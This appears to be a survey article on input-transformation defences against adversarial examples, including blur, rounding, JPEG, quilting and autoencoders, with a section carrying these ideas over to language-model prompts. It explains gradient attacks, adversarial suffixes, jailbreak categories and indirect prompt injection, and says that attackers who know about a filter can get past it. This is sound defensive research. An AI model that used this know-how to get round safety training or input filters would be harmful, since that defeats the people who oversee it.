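# Input transformations against adversarial perturbations, from image blurring to prompt rewriting

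## Adversarial inputs and the idea of altering them first

An input transformation is a function that alters an image, a prompt or a document before a neural network processes it. Defenders use these functions against adversarial perturbations, which are changes an attacker makes to an input so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. They hope the alteration will disrupt the attacker's change while preserving the input's meaning. Researchers first tried this on images, with blurring among the earliest methods, and later applied it to text given to language models.

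An adversarial example is an input that carries an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the change, and the image network AlexNet labelled every altered sample they displayed an ostrich. They found adversarial examples for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. The weakness is older than that paper. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists spam filters that researchers fooled in 2004 among the early cases in its taxonomy of attacks. Research on it continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which examines convolutional networks, the classic design for image recognition.

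### Following the gradient

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Its input is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the picture is in colour. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers to produce a score for each class. A last step turns the scores into probabilities, such as 0.9 for "panda" and the remaining 0.1 divided among the other classes.

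The loss is a number that measures how badly the network did on one picture. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the common choice, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each adjustable number went up a little. Engineers who train a network compute the gradient with respect to its internal weights and nudge the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone, uses the same algorithm to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and nudges the pixels so that the loss rises.

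Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the picture, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Every pixel moves by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In their panda picture ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and that was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used a much larger ε of 0.25. One of their networks then misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

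The change must be limited by a perturbation budget, or the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus. Researchers usually cap either the largest change to any single pixel or the total length of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) generalize this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to a set S of allowed perturbations, from which the attacker looks for the δ that makes the loss at x + δ as large as possible. Either cap is only a crude measure of whether a person would notice the change, and Mądry and colleagues call for better measures of perceptual similarity.

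A single step is a rough guess because the gradient changes as the picture changes, so Kurakin and colleagues repeat it. They move each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale, bring any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit, then recompute the gradient and repeat. With ε set to 8 and a random set of 102 photographs for each attack, the network Inception v3 classified 30.4% correctly after the single-step attack and none after a repeated version that steered each picture towards its least likely class.

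Mądry and colleagues use the same loop under the name projected gradient descent, where "projected" refers to the pulling back. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images, and the losses it reached were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjecture that an attacker using only gradients will not find anything much worse for the network. This conjecture explains why the repeated attack became the standard test, and why stopping only the single-step attack is very weak evidence that a defence works.

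### Why tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a model with no layers, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the products to get a score. Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, and raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 together add 1.0.

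If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel moves up or down by the same 0.01, most of the changes cancel. The expected shift is zero, and the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundred times smaller than before. The two perturbations have the same per-pixel size and the same total length, but they differ in whether the pixel changes are coordinated.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general form of the coordinated shift as ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels, m is the average size of the weights and ε is the per-pixel budget. If the weights are equal in size, random changes produce a shift of only about ε·m·√n, so the attacker's advantage over chance grows with the number of pixels.

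Real networks have many layers, and how well this sum describes them is in dispute. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption of near-linearity and rejected it, finding that a network's output bends more along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random one. The sum is therefore best treated as an illustration. The evidence for a gap between coordinated and random changes does not depend on it, because Szegedy and colleagues had already measured that gap directly. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, to handwritten digits, which made the digits hardly readable. The classifier still got 51% of them right, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

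The idea of altering the input comes from this. If the damage comes from thousands of small changes that all move the score in the same direction, a transformation that disrupts this alignment should undo most of it, even if the defender doesn't know the direction of each change. In the linear example, suppose a transformation randomizes the direction of nine in ten changes. The thousand that remain aligned shift the score by 0.1, and the randomized ones shift it by about another 0.01 in either direction, so the attack loses about 90% of its effect.

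Kurakin and colleagues found some evidence of this fragility when they printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that this process undid. With a perturbation budget of 16, the rate was 12.5% for single-step attacks and 72.2% for the more finely tuned repeated attacks that aimed at the least likely class. In a second experiment, they altered the image files directly. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the repeated attacks, while changing brightness or contrast did little. This fits the linear picture, since brightening an image shifts every pixel the same way and leaves the attacker's pattern in place.

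### A function in front of the model

An undefended system computes f(x), where f is the model and x is the input. A defended system computes f(g(x)), where g is the transformation. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) require g to remove the perturbation and keep enough of the image for the model to classify it. Meeting only one of these requirements is trivial, because g could remove every perturbation by always returning a blank grey square, or keep the whole image by returning x unchanged.

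A transformation strong enough to weaken an attack can also damage the input. Gu and Rigazio (2014) found this in one of the first tests, reported in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. A wide blur cut a convolutional network's error on attacked digits from 100% to 43.8% but raised its error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. For a simpler network, going from a narrow blur to a wide one raised both errors, from 43.5% to 62.8% on attacked digits and from 2.6% to 11.3% on clean ones. Past some point, a stronger transformation damages the digit more than it weakens the attack.

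Transforming the input is appealing partly because it leaves the model f unchanged. The main alternative, adversarial training, feeds attacked examples to the network while it learns. Mądry and colleagues achieved real robustness this way (46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs), but the method requires retraining the model and computing all the attacks. A user can transform the inputs to a model without being able to retrain or even inspect it.

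### Keeping score

Clean cost, robust accuracy and attack success rate measure how well such a defence works. Clean cost is the loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs. If a model gets 95 of 100 clean pictures right on its own and 92 with g in front, the clean cost is three points. If an attacker then perturbs all 100 pictures and the defended model still gets 60 right, its robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, but sources count attempts differently. If the attack turned 32 right answers into wrong ones, its success rate is 32 out of 92, or about 35%, among the pictures that the defended model classified correctly before the attack. Guo and colleagues instead count every prediction that the attack changed and divide by the total number of pictures. Robust accuracy is also limited by the model's accuracy on clean inputs. The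 network that Guo and colleagues defended gets only 76% of clean photographs right, so a score of 50% under attack is better than it looks.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. This is less of a handicap than it seems, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed against one network also fools others. Kurakin and colleagues fooled a phone app with printed images that they had computed against a different model.

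Guo and colleagues consider a grey-box attacker, between the white-box and black-box extremes, who knows the model's design and weights but not that its inputs are transformed first. Other sources use the term differently. NIST applies it to anything between the two extremes, and some writers on language models use it for an attacker who cannot see the model's weights at all.

An adaptive attacker knows about the transformation g and optimises the perturbation against g and the model f together. Gu and Rigazio warned in 2014 that this works, since a network with a cleaning stage in front is just a longer network. Good results against a grey-box attacker, who knows f but not g, therefore show only that g disrupts perturbations that weren't optimised against it.

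### Text as the input

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are often parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The same text can be cut in more than one way. For example, "studying" may be one token, or "study" followed by "ing". Gradient attacks on images do not carry over directly to text, because a pixel's value can change by 0.01 but a token can only be replaced by another token.

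Attackers also want different things from a language model. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for working malware, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. NIST sorts hand-written jailbreaks into two categories. Some create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for example through role-play. Others express the request in a form the model can still read but its refusal training hardly covered, such as a cipher or a less common language.

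In prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. Someone else hides instructions in a web page, an e-mail or a document to divert the model from the user's task when it reads that material on the user's behalf. This is possible because the model receives instructions and material through the same channel. NIST compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack that inserts commands into a database along with ordinary data. NIST classifies instructions hidden in such material as indirect prompt injection; its direct kind, in which users type the overriding instructions themselves, overlaps with jailbreaking.

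The closest text equivalent of a gradient attack on an image is the adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search that an attacker adds to a prompt to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The suffix typically reads as gibberish. The search usually looks for a string that makes the reply begin with words of agreement. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) uses as its test case a method that Zou and colleagues published the same year, which combines gradients with random search to choose the tokens. The method used 513,000 model evaluations across two models to find a 20-token suffix. Harmful requests to Vicuna, a small open chat model, succeeded 5% of the time without the suffix and 79% of the time with it. Attackers can also find a suffix on an open model and use it on a closed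 one.

Capping the size of the change makes little sense for prompts. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody checks the prompt by eye, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, and estimate that existing attacks on text need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

An adversarial suffix, like an image perturbation, comes from a search that tuned many small pieces to work together on a particular model, which gives some reason to expect that a rough alteration would break it too. Jain and colleagues compare image defences that encode a picture and rebuild it with a text defence in which another language model would paraphrase the prompt. There is much less reason to expect alteration to stop a jailbreak in fluent prose, or an instruction on a web page, because these attacks depend on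 the meaning of the words, which the transformation g has to preserve. It is therefore an open question how far the transformations that disturb image perturbations have counterparts for text, and whether those counterparts work, first against attackers who are unaware of them and then against attackers who know about them.

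## Gaussian blur, rounding and compression of images

The first input transformations that researchers used to defend image classifiers were common photo-editing operations: blurring a picture, rounding its colours to fewer shades, or saving it as a JPEG. None needs training, and a computer can usually apply them in under a millisecond. Researchers tested them mostly against attackers who did not know about the filter, which is the easiest case for the defender.

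### Blur as a frequency filter

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, so near pixels count for more than far ones. The blur width s, the standard deviation of that curve in pixels, sets how far the averaging reaches. A very small version applies the weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) first along the rows and then along the columns.

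A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, so blurring an attacked picture gives the same result as blurring the clean picture and the perturbation separately and adding the two. We can therefore follow the perturbation on its own. Suppose the attacker moves each pixel in a row by ε, and the blur gives each pixel a weight of 1/2 and its two neighbours 1/4 each. If the moves alternate between up and down, every pixel ends up with ε/2 − ε/4 − ε/4 = 0, and the blur erases the perturbation. If they follow the pattern ++−−, every pixel has one neighbour that moved the same way and one that moved the other way, which leaves ε/2 + ε/4 − ε/4 = ε/2. If all the pixels move up together, the result is ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε, and the perturbation is unchanged.

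The general rule is in terms of frequency. A pattern that repeats every n pixels has frequency w = 2π/n. The finest possible pattern repeats every two pixels and has w = π, while a constant shift has w = 0. Gaussian blur of width s multiplies whatever an image contains at frequency w by

exp(−s²w²/2)

After a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel (s = 1), a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel keeps 0.7% of its amplitude, one that repeats every four pixels keeps 29%, and one that repeats every sixteen keeps 93%. The blur weakens image detail at the same scale by the same factors. It therefore helps only if the perturbation is finer than the features the classifier relies on, and an attacker doesn't have to make it that fine.

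### Blurred digits

The blur experiment by Gu and Rigazio covered four digit-reading networks, with blur windows 5 or 11 pixels wide. The attacks took no account of the blur. These are the error rates, in per cent:

| Network | Clean, no blur | Clean, 5 | Clean, 11 | Attacked, no blur | Attacked, 5 | Attacked, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 99.9 | 43.5 | 62.8 |
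| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6 | 2.5 | 14.8 | 99.9 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 2.0 | 3.2 | 16.6 | 99.6 | 68.3 | 78.8 |
| Convolutional | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 100 | 53.8 | 43.8 |

Only the convolutional network gained from the wider window, which covers more than a third of the width of a 28-pixel digit.

Gu and Rigazio describe these results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the introduction, they say it is difficult to recover accuracy by adding noise or blur. In the discussion, they say blur significantly reduces the effect of the attack, and they infer that adversarial noise is mostly at high frequencies. The table is consistent with both descriptions, because blur roughly halved the error in the best cases but still left it dozens of times higher than on clean digits. The inference about frequencies is less well supported, because a wide blur damages the digit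 as well as the perturbation, and error rates alone can't separate the two effects.

### Rounding pixel values

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few evenly spaced shades. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) multiplies a pixel value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1, where i is the number of bits. With 3 bits, this leaves eight shades: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1.

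Suppose an attacker raises each pixel by 0.031, about 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the defense rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 1/7. A pixel at 0.44 rounds to 3/7, or 0.429. The attack raises it to 0.471, which also rounds to 0.429, so rounding removes the change. A pixel at 0.49 rounds to 0.429 as well, but the attack raises it to 0.521, which rounds to 4/7, or 0.571. In this case, rounding enlarges the change from 0.031 to 0.143.

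If the pixel values are spread evenly between the shades, these two effects cancel out. About 22% of the pixels cross a threshold and each moves by 0.143, which averages to 0.031 per pixel, the size of the attacker's original change. In the linear model, where many small coordinated changes add up, rounding would therefore not weaken the attack on average. Rounding is reliable only when most pixels lie far from a threshold.

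Handwritten digits meet that condition, since nearly every pixel is close to black or white. With 1 bit and a threshold at 0.5, a change of 0.30 can't flip any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Xu and colleagues found that 1-bit rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100% under one of the strongest attacks of the time, while accuracy on clean digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%. That attacker did not know about the rounding. They point out that an attacker who did could submit an image with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51, which looks plain grey to a person but becomes any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses after rounding.

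### Median filters and feature squeezing

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the middle value in the window. In a 3×3 window, it completely removes a single stray value, which a blur would spread over neighbouring pixels. It also keeps edges sharper than a blur does. But if the attacker raises every pixel in the window by the same amount, the median rises by that amount too.

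Xu and colleagues call rounding and smoothing "feature squeezing", because both map many different inputs onto one. They tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones. Besides the single-step and repeated gradient attacks, they used attacks by Carlini and Wagner, which search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer. One version keeps the total length of the change small, and another changes as few pixels as possible. They also tried non-local means, a smoothing method that averages each patch with similar patches elsewhere in the picture. The attacker knew everything about the network and nothing about the filters. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

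| Filter | Single-step | Repeated | Carlini–Wagner, short | Carlini–Wagner, few pixels | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 69.7 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 5 | 4 | 84 | 38 | 68.0 |
| Median, 2 × 2 | 22 | 28 | 81 | 85 | 65.4 |
| Non-local means | 10 | 25 | 87 | 43 | 65.4 |

Each attacked column covers 100 photographs that the bare network had classified correctly, so those figures can exceed the clean accuracy.

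The filters undid most of the sophisticated attacks but few of the crude ones. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) attributes this to the sophisticated attacks' goal of changing the input as little as possible, which makes them easy to filter out. In the experiment on photographs, the single-step perturbations were about four and a half times as long as the short Carlini–Wagner ones. So an attack that is stronger by the usual measure, because it changes the input less, can be weaker against a filter if the attacker doesn't know about the filter. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Xu and colleagues found median filtering more effective than Gaussian or mean smoothing.

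Xu and colleagues did not think any of these filters good enough to use alone, and proposed using them to detect attacks instead. The system classifies the original picture and several filtered copies. For each copy, it adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities, which gives a score from 0 (same answer) to 2 (completely different answers). If the largest score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the picture. They set the threshold to reject no more than about 5% of clean pictures. The detector caught 98% of successful attacks on digits and about 85% on small colour photographs and on ImageNet, again with an attacker who did not know about the defence. On ImageNet, however, it caught only 43% of the single-step attacks.

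### JPEG compression

JPEG also rounds, but it rounds the amounts of patterns in the picture rather than pixel values. The encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the cosine transform to rewrite each block as a sum of 64 fixed cosine patterns, which range from flat grey to a fine checkerboard. The transform is lossless, but the next step, quantisation, loses information because the encoder divides the amount of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger for finer patterns, because people hardly notice errors there. At quality 75 out of 100, the usual table for brightness has a step of 8 for the flat pattern and 50 for the finest one.

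Suppose an attacker moves the pixels of a smooth block up and down by 1, on the 0–255 scale, in a checkerboard. This adds about 6.6 to the amount of the finest pattern. JPEG rounds that amount to the nearest multiple of 50, so 6.6 becomes zero and the change is removed. If the attacker moves the pixels by 5, the amount is about 33, which JPEG rounds up to 50, making the pattern stronger. If the attacker brightens the whole block by 1, the amount of the flat pattern grows by 8, which is exactly one rounding step for that pattern, so the change passes through intact.

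JPEG compression restored less accuracy as perturbations grew in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016). The study applied JPEG at quality 75 to ImageNet photographs after a single-step attack designed without knowledge of the compression. Even the largest perturbations were barely visible to an untrained eye. The network, OverFeat, classified 58% of the clean photographs correctly. JPEG raised its accuracy under attack from 23% to 48% with a perturbation budget of 1, from 11% to 26% with a budget of 5, and from 9% to 17% with a budget of 10.

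They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help as much as JPEG. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked picture, shuffled them at random among the pixels, and added them back to the attacked picture. Accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget fell to 7%, compared with 23% without any defence, so the direction of JPEG's changes matters as well as their size. Dziugaite and colleagues suggested that natural photographs occupy a small region of all possible images, that adversarial perturbations push a picture out of it, and that JPEG pulls it part of the way back, but they said they did not know why it worked. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the effect mainly to the suppression of high frequencies. In that comparison JPEG2000, a later format, did better than JPEG, especially at high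 compression.

Even heavy compression often fails to undo large perturbations. Xu and colleagues note that in experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, JPEG at quality 10 undid at most 30% of the successful single-step attacks with a budget of 16. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), Shin and Song later bypassed JPEG by building a version that lets an attacker compute gradients through it.

### Crops, total variation and quilting

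Guo and colleagues expected that kind of bypass. They argued that a good transformation should be random and hard to differentiate, so they included three more elaborate methods alongside 3-bit rounding and JPEG compression at quality 75.

One defense, random cropping, cuts 30 random 90 × 90-pixel squares from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions over all of them. Cropping and enlarging move the perturbation, so its pixels no longer line up with the positions they were calculated for.

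Total variation minimisation throws away a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest. Let M be a mask that is 1 where a pixel stays and 0 elsewhere, let x be the input, and let ⊙ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. The method looks for the image z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

The first term makes z agree with the pixels that remain. The second, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns in each colour channel k:

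TV(z) = Σₖ [ Σᵢ ‖z(i,:,k) − z(i−1,:,k)‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖z(:,j,k) − z(:,j−1,k)‖₂ ]

Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03. Fine ripples have a high total variation and flat areas have none, so the method smooths ripples away. A sharp edge has the same total variation as a gradual slope of the same height, so, unlike blur, the method has no reason to soften edges. (The formula as printed writes the mask as 1 − X, although the text keeps the pixels where X is 1. With half of the pixels dropped, the mix-up makes no practical difference.)

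Image quilting replaces the input with a new picture built from 5 × 5 pixel patches, which come from a database of a million patches of clean photographs. For each position, it finds the patches most similar to the input, uses either the closest or a random one of the ten closest, and joins neighbouring patches along the least visible seam. Every pixel of the result comes from an unattacked photograph, but the attacker's pixels still influence which patches the algorithm picks.

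Guo and colleagues tested these transformations on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They used the single-step and repeated gradient attacks, a Carlini–Wagner attack, and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes as a flat surface and moves the image towards that surface. The attacker never knew about the transformation, but how much they knew about the network varied between tests.

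In the simplest experiment, the attacker had access to the exact network, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. Averaging predictions over crops gave 40–60% accuracy under attack, while total variation minimization and image quilting gave 30–40%. The highest possible accuracy was 76%. Cropping had an advantage because the network had seen random crops in training but no quilted images. Quilting also severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

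They then trained new networks on transformed images and reused the attacks computed against the old network. With perturbations about 6% as long as the image (treating both as vectors of pixel values), a ResNet-50 trained on quilted images classified 64–66% of attacked images and 70% of clean images correctly. The best combination used all three methods with a larger network, Inception-v4, and scored 70–72% under attack and 75% on clean images. These are the paper's most impressive figures, but the attacker computed the perturbations for a network that was no longer in use.

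Accuracy fell substantially when the attacker, still unaware of the transformation, could compute new attacks against the retrained networks. This table gives accuracies in per cent. Its last column shows a rival defence by Tramèr and colleagues, which trains a network on attacks made against several other networks.

| Attack | Crops | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
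| None | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
| Single-step | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| Repeated | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 22.2 |

Giving the attacker the right network was enough to reduce accuracy with quilting from about 65% to between 31% and 40%. Rounding and JPEG compression were weak in the same setting. The comparison with adversarial training also favours the transformations, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because part of the transformation defence was kept secret from the attacker, while adversarial training was fully disclosed. Other researchers later defeated these defences with attacks optimised through the transformation.

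### Attacks that survive blur

The frequency formula predicts that blur will fail against coarse perturbations, even if the attacker did not anticipate blur. Several experiments support this.

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a network without blur to produce perturbations in a single pass, and then blurred the attacked pictures. With a perturbation budget of 16, a blur of width 1.25 undid 8% of the successful attacks, compared with 23% for an iterative gradient attack. A blur of width 0.5 undid none of either kind. On street scenes, where the model has to label every pixel, the widest blur reduced the share of pixels with the attacker's chosen label from 96% to 70% at a budget of 10. Many of these perturbations contain recognisable shapes from the target or the original picture, which may be why they survive blurring, since shapes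 are coarser than noise.

A larger perturbation budget also compensates for blur. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, attacked networks that estimate distances from a single photograph, for instance to make a whole street scene appear 10% closer. They computed the perturbations without the blur. With a budget of 0.02 on a 0–1 scale, the predicted distances after blurring were still within about 3% of the attacker's target. Without blur, a budget of 0.002 gave the same precision. Even the larger perturbations were hard to see. Wong and colleagues showed 28 people 40 pairs of images, 20 of which included an image perturbed at the larger budget, and each person spotted one on average.

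Stickers on road signs are an even coarser perturbation. Raju and Lipasti (2019), in *BlurNet*, used an attack that places black and white stickers on stop signs, and found no obvious difference between the frequency content of clean and stickered signs. They computed the stickers against an undefended network and tested them on 40 signs. The attack succeeded on 90% of the signs without blur, 87.5% with a 3 × 3 blur (one sign fewer) and 67.5% with a 5 × 5 blur. Applying the 5 × 5 blur to the output of the network's first layer instead of the image reduced the attack's success rate to 17.5%, but accuracy on clean signs fell from 100% to 87.5%.

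Blur can work against a patch, however, if the patch depends on fine detail. In *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020) trained a 100 × 100 pixel patch that hid people from the object detector YOLO v3. The patch cut the detector's average confidence that a person was present from 0.90 to 0.19, and a 3 × 3 blur brought it back to 0.82. Random noise had no effect. The study used only 35 pictures, 32 of which had also been used to train the patch, and the patch's design did not account for blur. They had also not yet required neighbouring pixels in the patch to be similar, as an attacker who wanted to print it would.

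*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) studies attacks that make AI-generated images pass as real. JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' performance under attack, but stronger compression eliminated the gain. Blur had a similar effect. The altered images generally still passed as real, even though the attacks were not designed to withstand either filter.

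### Comparing filters across tasks and networks

No filter works best in every setting. In *ForensicsSAM* (2025), a study of detectors for doctored photographs, Gaussian blur recovered the most accuracy, while JPEG, random noise and resizing made only a marginal difference against a general-purpose attack. In *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn to control simulated machines from camera images, JPEG and median filtering did best against attackers unaware of them, but lost more of their benefit than random noise did once the attacker took the filter into account. Results also depended on the task, since a plate on a table stays recognisable after filtering, but a filter can blur the thin pole that a system has to balance on a cart. *MissClick* (2026) reports that JPEG and blur also sharply reduced the success of attackers unaware of the filters against models that read computer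 screens.

The network makes a difference too. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, compared six kinds of preprocessing on ResNet-50 and two compact networks for phones and cameras, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The compact designs save computation by filtering each channel of the image separately and mixing the channels afterwards. The test used 500 photographs that all three networks classified correctly and a single-step attack that did not know about the preprocessing. At the smallest budget, these percentages of attacks failed after filtering:

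| Filter | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 52.2 | 16.3 | 0.2 |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.2 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur, width 2 | 29.1 | 17.6 | 0.4 |
| Median, 5 × 5 | 22.1 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 0.6 |
| Shrinking by half and enlarging | 15.7 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

The paper defines these percentages as shares of all attacked images, but they only match the counts when calculated as shares of successful attacks. For example, 52.2% is 246 of 471. The best result was against an extremely faint attack, with a budget of 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, about an eighth of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. At the larger budgets, MobileNetV2 recovered from fewer than 9% of the attacks.

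Mukta and colleagues conclude that preprocessing fails on compact networks because of their design. The gap between ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 partly supports this, but the EfficientNetB0 results look unreliable. At every attack budget, that network's attacked images differed from the originals by the same amount, a typical error of 59% of the full brightness range. The paper attributes this to the network's internal scaling of its inputs and excludes the network from its comparison of image quality, but not from its comparison of defences. A scaling fault would also explain why no filter helped and why the size of the attack made no difference. The same doubt applies to the accuracy lost by filtering clean images, which the paper reports only for this network and which ranges from 8 to 45 percentage points.

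Two of the paper's other claims conflict with earlier results. It presents these filters as untested on such compact networks, but the photograph classifier of Xu and colleagues was a MobileNet, and a median filter restored the correct label for 81–85% of the pictures altered by Carlini–Wagner attacks that aimed for a small Euclidean change or few changed pixels. The paper also argues that, since the single-step attack is the weakest, any stronger attack would do even better against the filters. That is reasonable to expect if the attacker knows about the filter, but in Xu's and Kurakin's experiments with unaware attackers, the single-step attack was among the hardest to undo.

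Mukta and colleagues suggest using the filters to detect attacks instead, along the lines of feature squeezing, which rejects a picture when filtering changes the prediction a lot. But they report that filtering changed the predictions for clean pictures and mostly didn't change those for attacked pictures, so their rule would tend to reject the clean ones.

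## Encoder-decoder networks that reconstruct the image

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns from examples what a certain kind of picture looks like, then rebuilds each input from those learned patterns. A blur or a JPEG encoder, by contrast, applies the same rule to every picture, whatever it shows. Researchers tried autoencoders against adversarial images as early as 2014 and found a weakness that also affected most later designs.

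### Squeezing an image through a narrow layer

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the image x into a shorter list of numbers h, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image y of the original size. In the simplest version each half is a single layer:

h = s(Wₑx + bₑ), y = s(W_d h + b_d)

The matrices W and offsets b hold the adjustable weights, and s is a fixed non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the reconstruction loss, which is usually the mean squared difference between the n pixels of the input and the output:

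L = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

An autoencoder whose code is as long as the image could reach zero loss by copying everything, including a perturbation. A code of 128 numbers can't hold an arbitrary 784-pixel image, so the network has to use it for features the training images share, such as the strokes and loops of digits. A perturbation that looks like faint static has little in common with those features, so the decoder should fail to rebuild it. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) explains that the autoencoder moves an attacked image back towards the small region that natural images occupy, which is similar to how Dziugaite and colleagues explained JPEG.

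The linear case shows how much this might help. Without the function s, the best autoencoder keeps the part of the image that lies along 128 directions and discards the other 656. A random perturbation keeps on average 128/784, or about 16%, of its squared length, which is about 40% of its length. But a perturbation that the attacker builds from those 128 directions passes through unchanged. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) tested linear transformations of this kind and found that they roughly doubled the resources needed by an attacker who knew about them.

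A denoising autoencoder g learns to recover a clean image from a noisy one. In *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022) minimise the mean squared difference between g(x + σn) and the clean image x, where n is Gaussian noise. They pick the strength σ at random between zero and a maximum so that the network doesn't specialise in one noise level. The defender trains the network without adversarial examples and hopes that learning to undo random changes will also enable it to undo an attacker's changes.

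### Autoencoders on handwritten digits

Gu and Rigazio used an autoencoder with layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units. They trained it to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and to return clean digits unchanged. They then repeated the training with attacks on each of their four classifiers, to see whether an autoencoder trained on attacks on one network could clean up attacks on another. In a separate test, they trained denoising autoencoders on Gaussian noise alone, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

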